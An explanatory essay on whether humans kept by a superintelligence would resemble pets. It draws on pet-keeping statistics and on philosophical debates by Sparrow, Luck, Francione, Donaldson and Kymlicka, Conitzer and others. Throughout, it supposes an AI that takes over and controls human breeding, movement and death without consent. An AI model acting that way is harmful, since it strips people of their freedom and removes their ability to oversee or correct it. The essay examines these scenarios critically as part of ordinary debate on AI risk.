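A keeper that wants as much of a trait as possible might not bother with humans. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares question the hope that a superintelligence would keep people around because they are interesting. They doubt that it would feel anything like fascination, since it could learn about the world without that feeling, just as a chess computer wins without feeling determined. Even if it did feel fascination, they argue, it could build minds that were far more interesting to it than people.

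The same argument applies to nearly anything an AI might enjoy in people. If it liked conversation, it could design a better talker, and if it liked gratitude, it could build something that was constantly grateful. Humans would be the best choice only if they had more of the trait than anything else the AI could make from the same resources, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

The idealised human that Oliver Habryka described in the discussion with Christiano would be one such substitute. He speculated that, for a language model, this might be a mind much better suited to producing internet text than any real person's. Actual humans would look to the model like poor examples of what it cared about. Habryka said that he too, on reflection, might stop favouring the creatures that happened to be alive now over others that could exist instead.

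Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that valued humans as part of its own history. They think it could be satisfied with preserved brains, or with a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. If such an AI took over, the most plausible way they can think of for humans to go on living is for it to sell a copy of the record to distant aliens, who would run digital humans for their own purposes.

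Christiano replied to Habryka that he meant a different kind of caring. Someone who is kind in his sense cares about the creatures that already exist and has no reason to replace them with others that are easier to please. He thought it was typical of utilitarians to weigh possible creatures equally with actual ones and be willing to leave nothing for the actual ones, but very unusual among ordinary people, who consult those they are trying to help.

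People's attachment to their pets supports him to some extent. Hardly anyone would swap a dog they have had for eight years for a friendlier, better-trained one. They may have chosen the dog for its friendliness, but by now they care about that particular dog. A superintelligence attached to particular people in this way wouldn't trade them for better ones.

The next generation doesn't get the same protection. When a dog dies, its owner may go to a breeder and pick a puppy partly for its looks and temperament, or choose a different breed. Owners can be devoted to every dog they have while their choices help change what dogs are. Similarly, an AI might treat everyone alive today very well and still decide what sort of people come after them.

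Christiano's version of kindness should prevent some of this, because existing people have strong views about their children and the future of humanity. An AI that respected those views wouldn't breed their grandchildren for docility. But it would have to keep respecting those views after the people who held them had died. It might also get each generation to agree to one small change, the sort of drift that worried Soares.

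A simpler form of kindness might be safer. Vladimir Nesov, who also took part in the discussion, proposed, as a first approximation, that the AI give humans some resources and strictly leave them alone. Humans would then be more like wolves on a reserve than like dogs. They would lose most of the help a superintelligence could give them, but would probably stay much as they are.

### Would a docile descendant count as human survival?

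Suppose a superintelligence breeds humans for docility and produces a healthy, contented population of several billion. Whether that counts as humanity surviving depends on what about humanity one wanted to preserve.

A biologist who looked only at descent would call docile, kept people human as long as they came from us and could still have children with us. But dogs show how little that guarantees. Dogs and wolves can interbreed, and researchers don't agree on whether they are one species. McMillan and colleagues use a scientific name that classes the dog as a kind of wolf, while Garamszegi and Kolm use one that classes it as its own species. If every wild wolf died tomorrow, some biologists could truthfully say that wolves were not extinct, because a billion dogs remained, but that would comfort few people who care about wolves.

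Change alone can't mean that humanity has died out, though. Many adults can now digest milk, for example, which hardly anyone could 10,000 years ago, yet nobody thinks humanity died out in the meantime. Most parents also hope their children will differ from them in some ways, ideally by being healthier or kinder.

It is also hard to say when docile people would stop being human. After three generations of the breeding described above, the average person would be like the most docile 2% of people alive now, who are obviously human. But most of today's range of docility would be gone. If the spread stayed the same, only about one person in 56 would be as defiant as the average person is today. About one in 60,000 would be as defiant as today's most defiant 2%, and the keeper wouldn't let that person have children. After ten generations, if the equation still held, the average person would be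 more docile than anyone who has ever lived.

People who care more about what humans can do than about their ancestry would probably object well before that. They might want people to argue, change their minds, refuse orders and make their own plans. A population that had lost these abilities could continue the human line without keeping much of what they valued in it. People with this view could also accept descendants very unlike us, perhaps much cleverer or longer-lived, as long as those abilities remained.

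The docile people might see nothing wrong with their lives. *Are we the Wolves now?* asks whether people bred to be calm, healthy and free of deep dissatisfaction would have any reason to complain, and finds it easier to feel that such a life is wrong than to prove it. They might well be happier than most people are now. As McGreevy and colleagues emphasise, a flat-faced dog can still want to run when its body won't let it, because breeders have changed dogs' bodies faster than their motives. A more thorough keeper could change the motives too, so that no frustrated desires remained.

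The contentment of humans bred as pets would be weak evidence that the change had been good for humanity, because their keeper would have selected them for being content. They would be equally satisfied whether or not it had preserved what their ancestors cared about. People alive now are in a better position to judge, since nobody has bred them to approve, but they may disagree. Some would be glad of any happy descendants, while others would regard a tame humanity as a different species that had replaced us.

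## Control over movement, breeding and death

A superintelligence could be fond of the humans it kept, and have no wish to change them, and still make most of the large decisions in their lives. People do this with pets they love. In the *PAW Mini Report 2025*, a survey of 5,387 UK owners of dogs, cats and rabbits by the veterinary charity PDSA, 91% said their pet improved their life and 68% called it their best friend. Owners like these also decide where their pet may go, whether it has young, who it lives with and, quite often, when it dies.

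### Decisions that owners make

Most owners prevent their dogs and cats from breeding. In the UK, owners have had 64% of pet dogs and 84% of pet cats neutered, according to PDSA. Maddie's Fund (2025), an American animal charity, reports similar results from a University of Tennessee survey of more than 5,000 households, in which 27% of dogs and 16% of cats could still breed.

Pet populations can withstand widespread sterilisation because dogs and cats have large litters, but humans have smaller families. If a keeper sterilised 64% of people before they had children, the rest would need about 5.6 children per couple to keep the population steady (2 ÷ 0.36). At 84%, the rate for cats, they would need 12.5. Humanity could survive the lower rate, but nearly two-thirds of people would never have a child.

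Owners have a decent reason for neutering their pets, since unwanted puppies and kittens often end up in shelters. An AI that kept humans might have an equally decent reason to sterilize them, such as a shortage of space, and like pet owners, it might do so without consent.

Owners can also hand their pets to somebody else, because the law in most countries treats pets as property. According to the ASPCA's *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics*, 5.8 million dogs and cats entered American shelters and rescues in 2025. Owners had given up 30% of them, or about 1.7 million. Many people who give up a pet are in difficulty themselves. In the Tennessee survey, one in four families that struggled to get veterinary care reported bad outcomes such as giving up the animal or having a vet put it down.

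People adopted 4.2 million shelter animals that year, and shelters euthanised about 597,000 (320,000 dogs and 277,000 cats). ASPCA says the euthanasia rate fell from 10% in 2019 to 8% in 2025. The 597,000 deaths are just over 10% of 5.8 million, so ASPCA presumably calculates the rate on some other basis. ASPCA's announcement of the same data, *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026), gives 757,000 "non-live outcomes", a broader category. Best Friends Animal Society, which campaigns against killing in shelters, counts only the animals that shelters would have had to save for every shelter to reach a 90% survival rate. Its figure is lower, at around 400,000 for 2025, down from 1.03 million in 2016.

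These totals leave out the many pets that die at their own vet's practice. San Diego Humane Society's *Asilomar Accord Statistics* (2025) records that owners brought in 3,529 of the society's 37,367 incoming animals for euthanasia in its 2025 financial year. The society classed all 3,529 as unhealthy.

Euthanasia is often the kindest choice for a dog in pain with no hope of recovery, and few owners make it lightly. In debates about assisted dying for humans, though, nearly everyone treats the patient's own request as essential. A dog can't make one, so its owner has to judge whether its life is still worth living. A superintelligence might judge human lives in the same way. Even if it were right more often than dog owners are, people could still object that it hadn't asked them.

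### Indoor dogs, roaming cats and street dogs

Some pets decide much more than others. A dog that lives indoors goes out when somebody takes it. In PDSA's survey, 75% of dog owners walked their dog at least once a day, but 38% walked it for half an hour or less in total. Only 56% said a typical walk included exercise off the lead or on a long lead. Among the owners who gave short walks, 28% said their dog didn't need any more exercise.

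A cat with a cat flap has much more freedom. It chooses where to go and whom to spend time with, and some cats move in with a neighbour who feeds them better. About 64% of UK cat owners say their cat can get outdoors every day, and 37% say it hunts. But the owner can lock the flap at any time. According to Woodgreen (2024), a British pet charity, 31% of cats live entirely indoors, up from 15% in 2011. Many owners presumably keep their cats in to protect them from traffic and fights.

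Street dogs go where they like, choose their own mates and have no owner controlling them, though a city may decide to cull them. They also have nobody to treat a broken leg or feed them when they can't find enough food.

Pets under tighter control tend to live more comfortably, but not always. A cat that roams the neighbourhood can still have a warm bed and a vet. A kind superintelligence could presumably offer humans much better terms than the cat gets, such as a whole planet to roam, children if they wanted them and no death they hadn't asked for, and it is less obvious what would be wrong with that arrangement.

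### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who starts from the remark about pets attributed to Minsky, thinks people would still have lost their freedom. His 2023 argument relies on Philip Pettit, who revived an old "republican" idea of freedom.

Pettit thinks people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them, contrary to the more familiar view of freedom. He says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary if the people affected have no control over it. His example is a horse whose rider lets it wander where it pleases but can pull on the reins whenever he changes his mind.

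*Digital Domination* (2025) explains the idea with the example of a slave whose master leaves him alone. The slave expects the master to step in if he does anything unwelcome, so he behaves as the master wishes, and the master controls him without doing anything. Interference isn't always domination, either. A tax takes people's money, but it doesn't dominate them if they control the government that sets it.

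In *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) breaks the argument into numbered premises, slightly rearranged here:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
4. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
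5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck compares developing superintelligence to boarding a plane. People fly despite the chance of a crash because they will most likely arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home without asking how likely a crash was. Similarly, if life as a pet is the best outcome of developing superintelligence and is also a bad one, people can decide against developing it without knowing how likely the worse outcomes are.

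Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator even if, as most people first object, it interfered only for their own good. The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and then do it, much as civil servants carry out policy. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but citizens of a free country must also be able to stop their government and, in the last resort, overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

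*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contrasts superintelligence with central banks. Legislators let central banks run themselves, but they can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. Republicans would reform an institution that gained too much power over people, but reform can't remove power that comes from a gap in ability. People might keep a legal right to overrule a superintelligence, but the right would be useless if they couldn't enforce it.

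Sparrow also considers an AI guaranteed never to turn against people. He argues that if the AI could still destroy people should it ever want to, they would depend on what it wants. Only an AI that was unable to act against human interests would leave them free. Sparrow isn't sure that something with such rigid desires would count as an agent, and he doubts that people could impose those desires on a superintelligence. If they managed it, they would also make its idea of human interests permanent, including any mistakes in it.

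His last argument uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test. In a free society, people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even if one is much richer. Humans could not do this with a superintelligence. They would know they lived only with its permission, so they would try to please it, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them. They would also find it harder to plan, because they would keep wondering how it might react.

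The eyeball test gives weaker support than the rest of the argument because it assumes that people can usually tell whether they are dominated. After a few centuries of good treatment, people might feel at ease with their keeper, and a population bred for docility certainly would. They would then pass the test even though they were as dominated as before.

### Luck's reply

Luck doubts that rigid desires would stop an AI from being an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. Many religious believers hold that God can't want anything immoral but still regard God as an agent. So an AI that can't want to harm people could perhaps still be a genuine intelligence. By Sparrow's own standard, such an AI might not dominate people. But nobody knows how to build one, and people living under it would have to trust that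 it couldn't want to harm them.

Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who could interfere in people's lives at will and whom they couldn't overthrow. If Sparrow is right, everyone should hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

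Some atheists would happily accept this conclusion. Christopher Hitchens, for example, compared living under God to living in North Korea. Comparing a superintelligence to God is also generous to the AI, because God is good by definition in this argument, while a superintelligence would be only as good as its training made it.

Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines humans who have grown decadent with the help of a superintelligence and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one version, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In another, the AI prevents the attack. Only the second AI dominates people, but the second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible under a power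 that interferes only when it is right to do so.

He takes a more ordinary example from family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably dominate their children, because removing their power to do so would also remove the care and intimacy that children need. She thinks parents should dominate their children as little as possible.

The alien example shows that it can be good for someone to stop people from committing an atrocity, but not that it would be good for anyone to have a pet owner's power over where people live or whether they have children. The comparison with parents has a similar limit, as Luck partly recognises. Children grow up, and in the meantime a court can take them away from a cruel parent. Luck argues only that the loss of freedom might be acceptable if a superintelligence were the right sort of ruler, and he isn't confident that it would be.

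Other philosophers would reject the second premise, that freedom requires the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* cites Ian Carter among those who prefer to define freedom as non-interference. They can accept that a slave with a kind master is partly unfree, because the master might interfere at any time. But on their view, the loss of freedom depends on how likely interference is, so an AI that was almost certain never to interfere would leave people almost entirely free.

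The two definitions lead to different conclusions only if the superintelligence is an extremely reliable keeper. If there is a real chance that it will change its mind, both sides have reason to worry.

### Is being a pet bad in itself?

Many people value freedom instrumentally, because people usually know better than anyone else what suits them and because rulers with unchecked power have a terrible record. A superintelligence that understood people well and could be trusted would remove much of this case for freedom. Someone who values freedom only for these reasons might then be glad to let the superintelligence decide for them.

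Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe roughly this arrangement. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a society in which humans live long lives, don't need to work and have almost complete personal liberty. Many readers would like to live there. Others see its humans as beloved pets, because no human could stop the Minds if they decided to start a war.

One contributor to an online discussion of AI risk has argued that being a happy pet is better than being dead, and that nothing in human values clearly forbids being a pet. If those values come from evolution, the contributor reasoned, AI owners had no part in shaping them, because human ancestors had none. Those ancestors did sometimes live under overwhelmingly powerful rulers, and rebelling against someone like Genghis Khan made them less likely to leave descendants. If values come from experience instead, most people's experience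 includes being raised by parents much more powerful than they were, and they have mixed feelings about it. The contributor added that many people today depend on others for their living and still have lives worth living.

The conclusion that being a pet is better than dying is hard to dispute, but it is much weaker than the claim that being a pet isn't bad. Losing a leg is also better than dying, but it is still bad. People have risked their lives to escape slavery, which suggests that they mind being owned, although most of them were also escaping cruelty. A clearer example is an old person who turns down a good care home to keep living alone in a draughty house. Some people gladly give up most of their choices to enter a monastery, but they chose to enter, and most can leave.

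Comparing life as a pet with death also makes sense only once those are the only two options left. While people can still decide whether to build a superintelligence, they can hold out for something better. The contributor accepts that a treaty to stop development might be right, because it would give researchers time to make AIs that cared more about people. But the contributor thinks the decision should depend on the risk of extinction, not on a dislike of being pets.

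Another contributor pointed out that humans could be pets collectively while living freely as individuals. If AIs respected everyone's property and left them alone, people could marry, travel and argue as they do now, but human decisions would no longer affect the course of civilisation. Most individuals have very little effect on it today, but together they still decide which laws and governments they live under, which pets cannot do.

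### Property or members

Animal ethicists have a similar dispute about real pets. Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, thinks pet-keeping is wrong however kind the owner is. Because the law treats pets as property, owners largely decide how much their animals' interests count, and a loving owner is one who gives them a lot of weight. Francione also objects to domestication because it creates animals that depend on people all their lives for food, company and permission to go outside. He thinks people should look after the pets that already exist, and has shared his home with rescued dogs, but he would stop breeding new ones even if that meant dogs died out.

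Applied mechanically to kept humans, Francione's position would mean caring for everyone alive and preventing any more births. That would not seem to respect people who wanted children. Francione could reply that humans, unlike most pet dogs, might be able to live independently again, so their keeper should let them go.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree that people treat domestic animals unjustly but reject Francione's remedy. They compare the animals' situation to the end of slavery in America, where justice required that the freed people become citizens, not that they die out. They also deny that dependence is degrading, because every human depends on others at some stage and some severely disabled people do so throughout their lives.

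They propose treating domestic animals as members of a shared community, with a right to live in it and to have their interests count in its decisions. A dog can't vote, but people who know it well can learn what it wants from its behavior and speak for it.

Humans could get far more from such an arrangement than dogs could, because they can say what they want, organize politically and object to decisions. Sparrow would presumably still call it domination, since the superintelligence could stop listening whenever it liked. Children and disabled people have some protection against this because other humans can enforce their rights. Even so, people would probably prefer a superintelligence that listened, just as most employees prefer a boss who listens even when they can't overrule them.

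### Care and obedience

A keeper that listens to people may still have to choose between what they want and what is good for them. A dog that could give orders would probably ask for more food and no visits to the vet. An owner who obeyed would soon have an overweight, unvaccinated dog, so owners who love their dogs overrule them.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer takes this problem to an extreme in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Through seven short invented memoirs, he imagines humans whose purpose is to do what ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is best for ants.

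| What the humans do | What happens to the ants |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and kill anteaters, but never study the world | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans have no idea why |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters by any means | The humans farm anteaters and release them beside colonies, where they eat some ants before the humans kill them |
| Study science in their spare time but keep to the old tasks | The humans identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
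| Give information and never act | The ants learn where food is but can't understand infectious disease |
| Use science, but take only actions that ants would recognise | The humans lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Protect the ants by any means that leaves ant hills unchanged | The ants are safe on Earth while humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to defend them |
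| Work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do | A council decides to send some ants on journeys close to the speed of light |

In the first five memoirs, the ants' limited understanding either misleads the humans or stops them from helping. The sixth is safer, and Conitzer thinks some people might settle for it. But the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different ant hills, and the rule against changing ant hills prevents this.

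The council in the seventh memoir has more freedom to help, but the answer it is looking for may not exist. An ant that understood travel near the speed of light would no longer be much like an ant, so it is unclear what an actual ant would want from it. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would, as Conitzer points out, be following human ideas about what is good for ants.

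A superintelligence might face the same choice with people. It could do only what they asked and watch them suffer things it knew how to prevent, or it could help them in ways nobody had requested or could understand. The second option is much closer to how people treat pets. Conitzer thinks someone who believes in objective moral truths might be more comfortable with that option, because a superintelligence would be more likely than humans to discover those truths.

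The analogy may exaggerate the gap, though. Unlike ants, which can't understand disease at all, people can learn a good deal from a patient teacher, and they already consent to operations they understand only roughly. Conitzer allows that, with enough help, humans might be able to contribute usefully to a superintelligence's decisions. He doesn't think anyone can be confident of this, since physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

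### Domestication by convenience

People could hand over many of their decisions long before a machine was able to seize them. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Matt Jones (2026) describes domestication through comfort and care. He thinks visions of a superintelligent takeover distract from more immediate dangers such as disinformation, and he focuses on AI that people already use or soon could. In his account, wolves came to the campfire for warmth and scraps, without being forced. He asks where AI's campfires are and who is choosing to sit beside them.

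He compares possible human lives to those of five animals. If people lived like dogs, AI would order their groceries, catch illnesses before symptoms appeared and organise their social lives. They would be safe and comfortable, but would gradually stop providing for themselves. If they lived like cats, AI would help without supervising them, and they could refuse its help or walk away. People living like reptiles would have real choices inside boundaries that someone else had designed. Those living like birds would keep their intelligence and creativity, but in cages too rigid to accommodate them. Those living like fish would depend on an artificial environment for everything, so they would stay healthy only as long as whoever ran it was kind and competent. In biological terms, all of this would be taming rather than domestication.

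Jones's most concrete example is the monitoring of older people at home. Companies and researchers are developing sensors that track them, detect falls and call for help when their routines change. Families have good reason to find this reassuring, but such systems also define what counts as healthy behaviour and send information about the older person to somebody else. Jones's team at Swansea University worked with older people on an alternative that gave the data back to the people it described, as heat maps, physical objects and AI-written stories about life in their homes. The Swansea system still monitors the home, but the people living there decide what the data means.

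He calls the general remedy "re-wilding", meaning fewer controls and more room for inefficient or unpredictable choices. Of his five animals, the cat comes closest to this, because it can refuse and leave. But it can do so only while its owner leaves the flap unlocked, so in Pettit's sense it is as dominated as the dog. People who use AI today are better off than the cat, since they can stop using it without anyone's permission. Stopping will become harder if their doctors, employers and shops all come to assume they have it.
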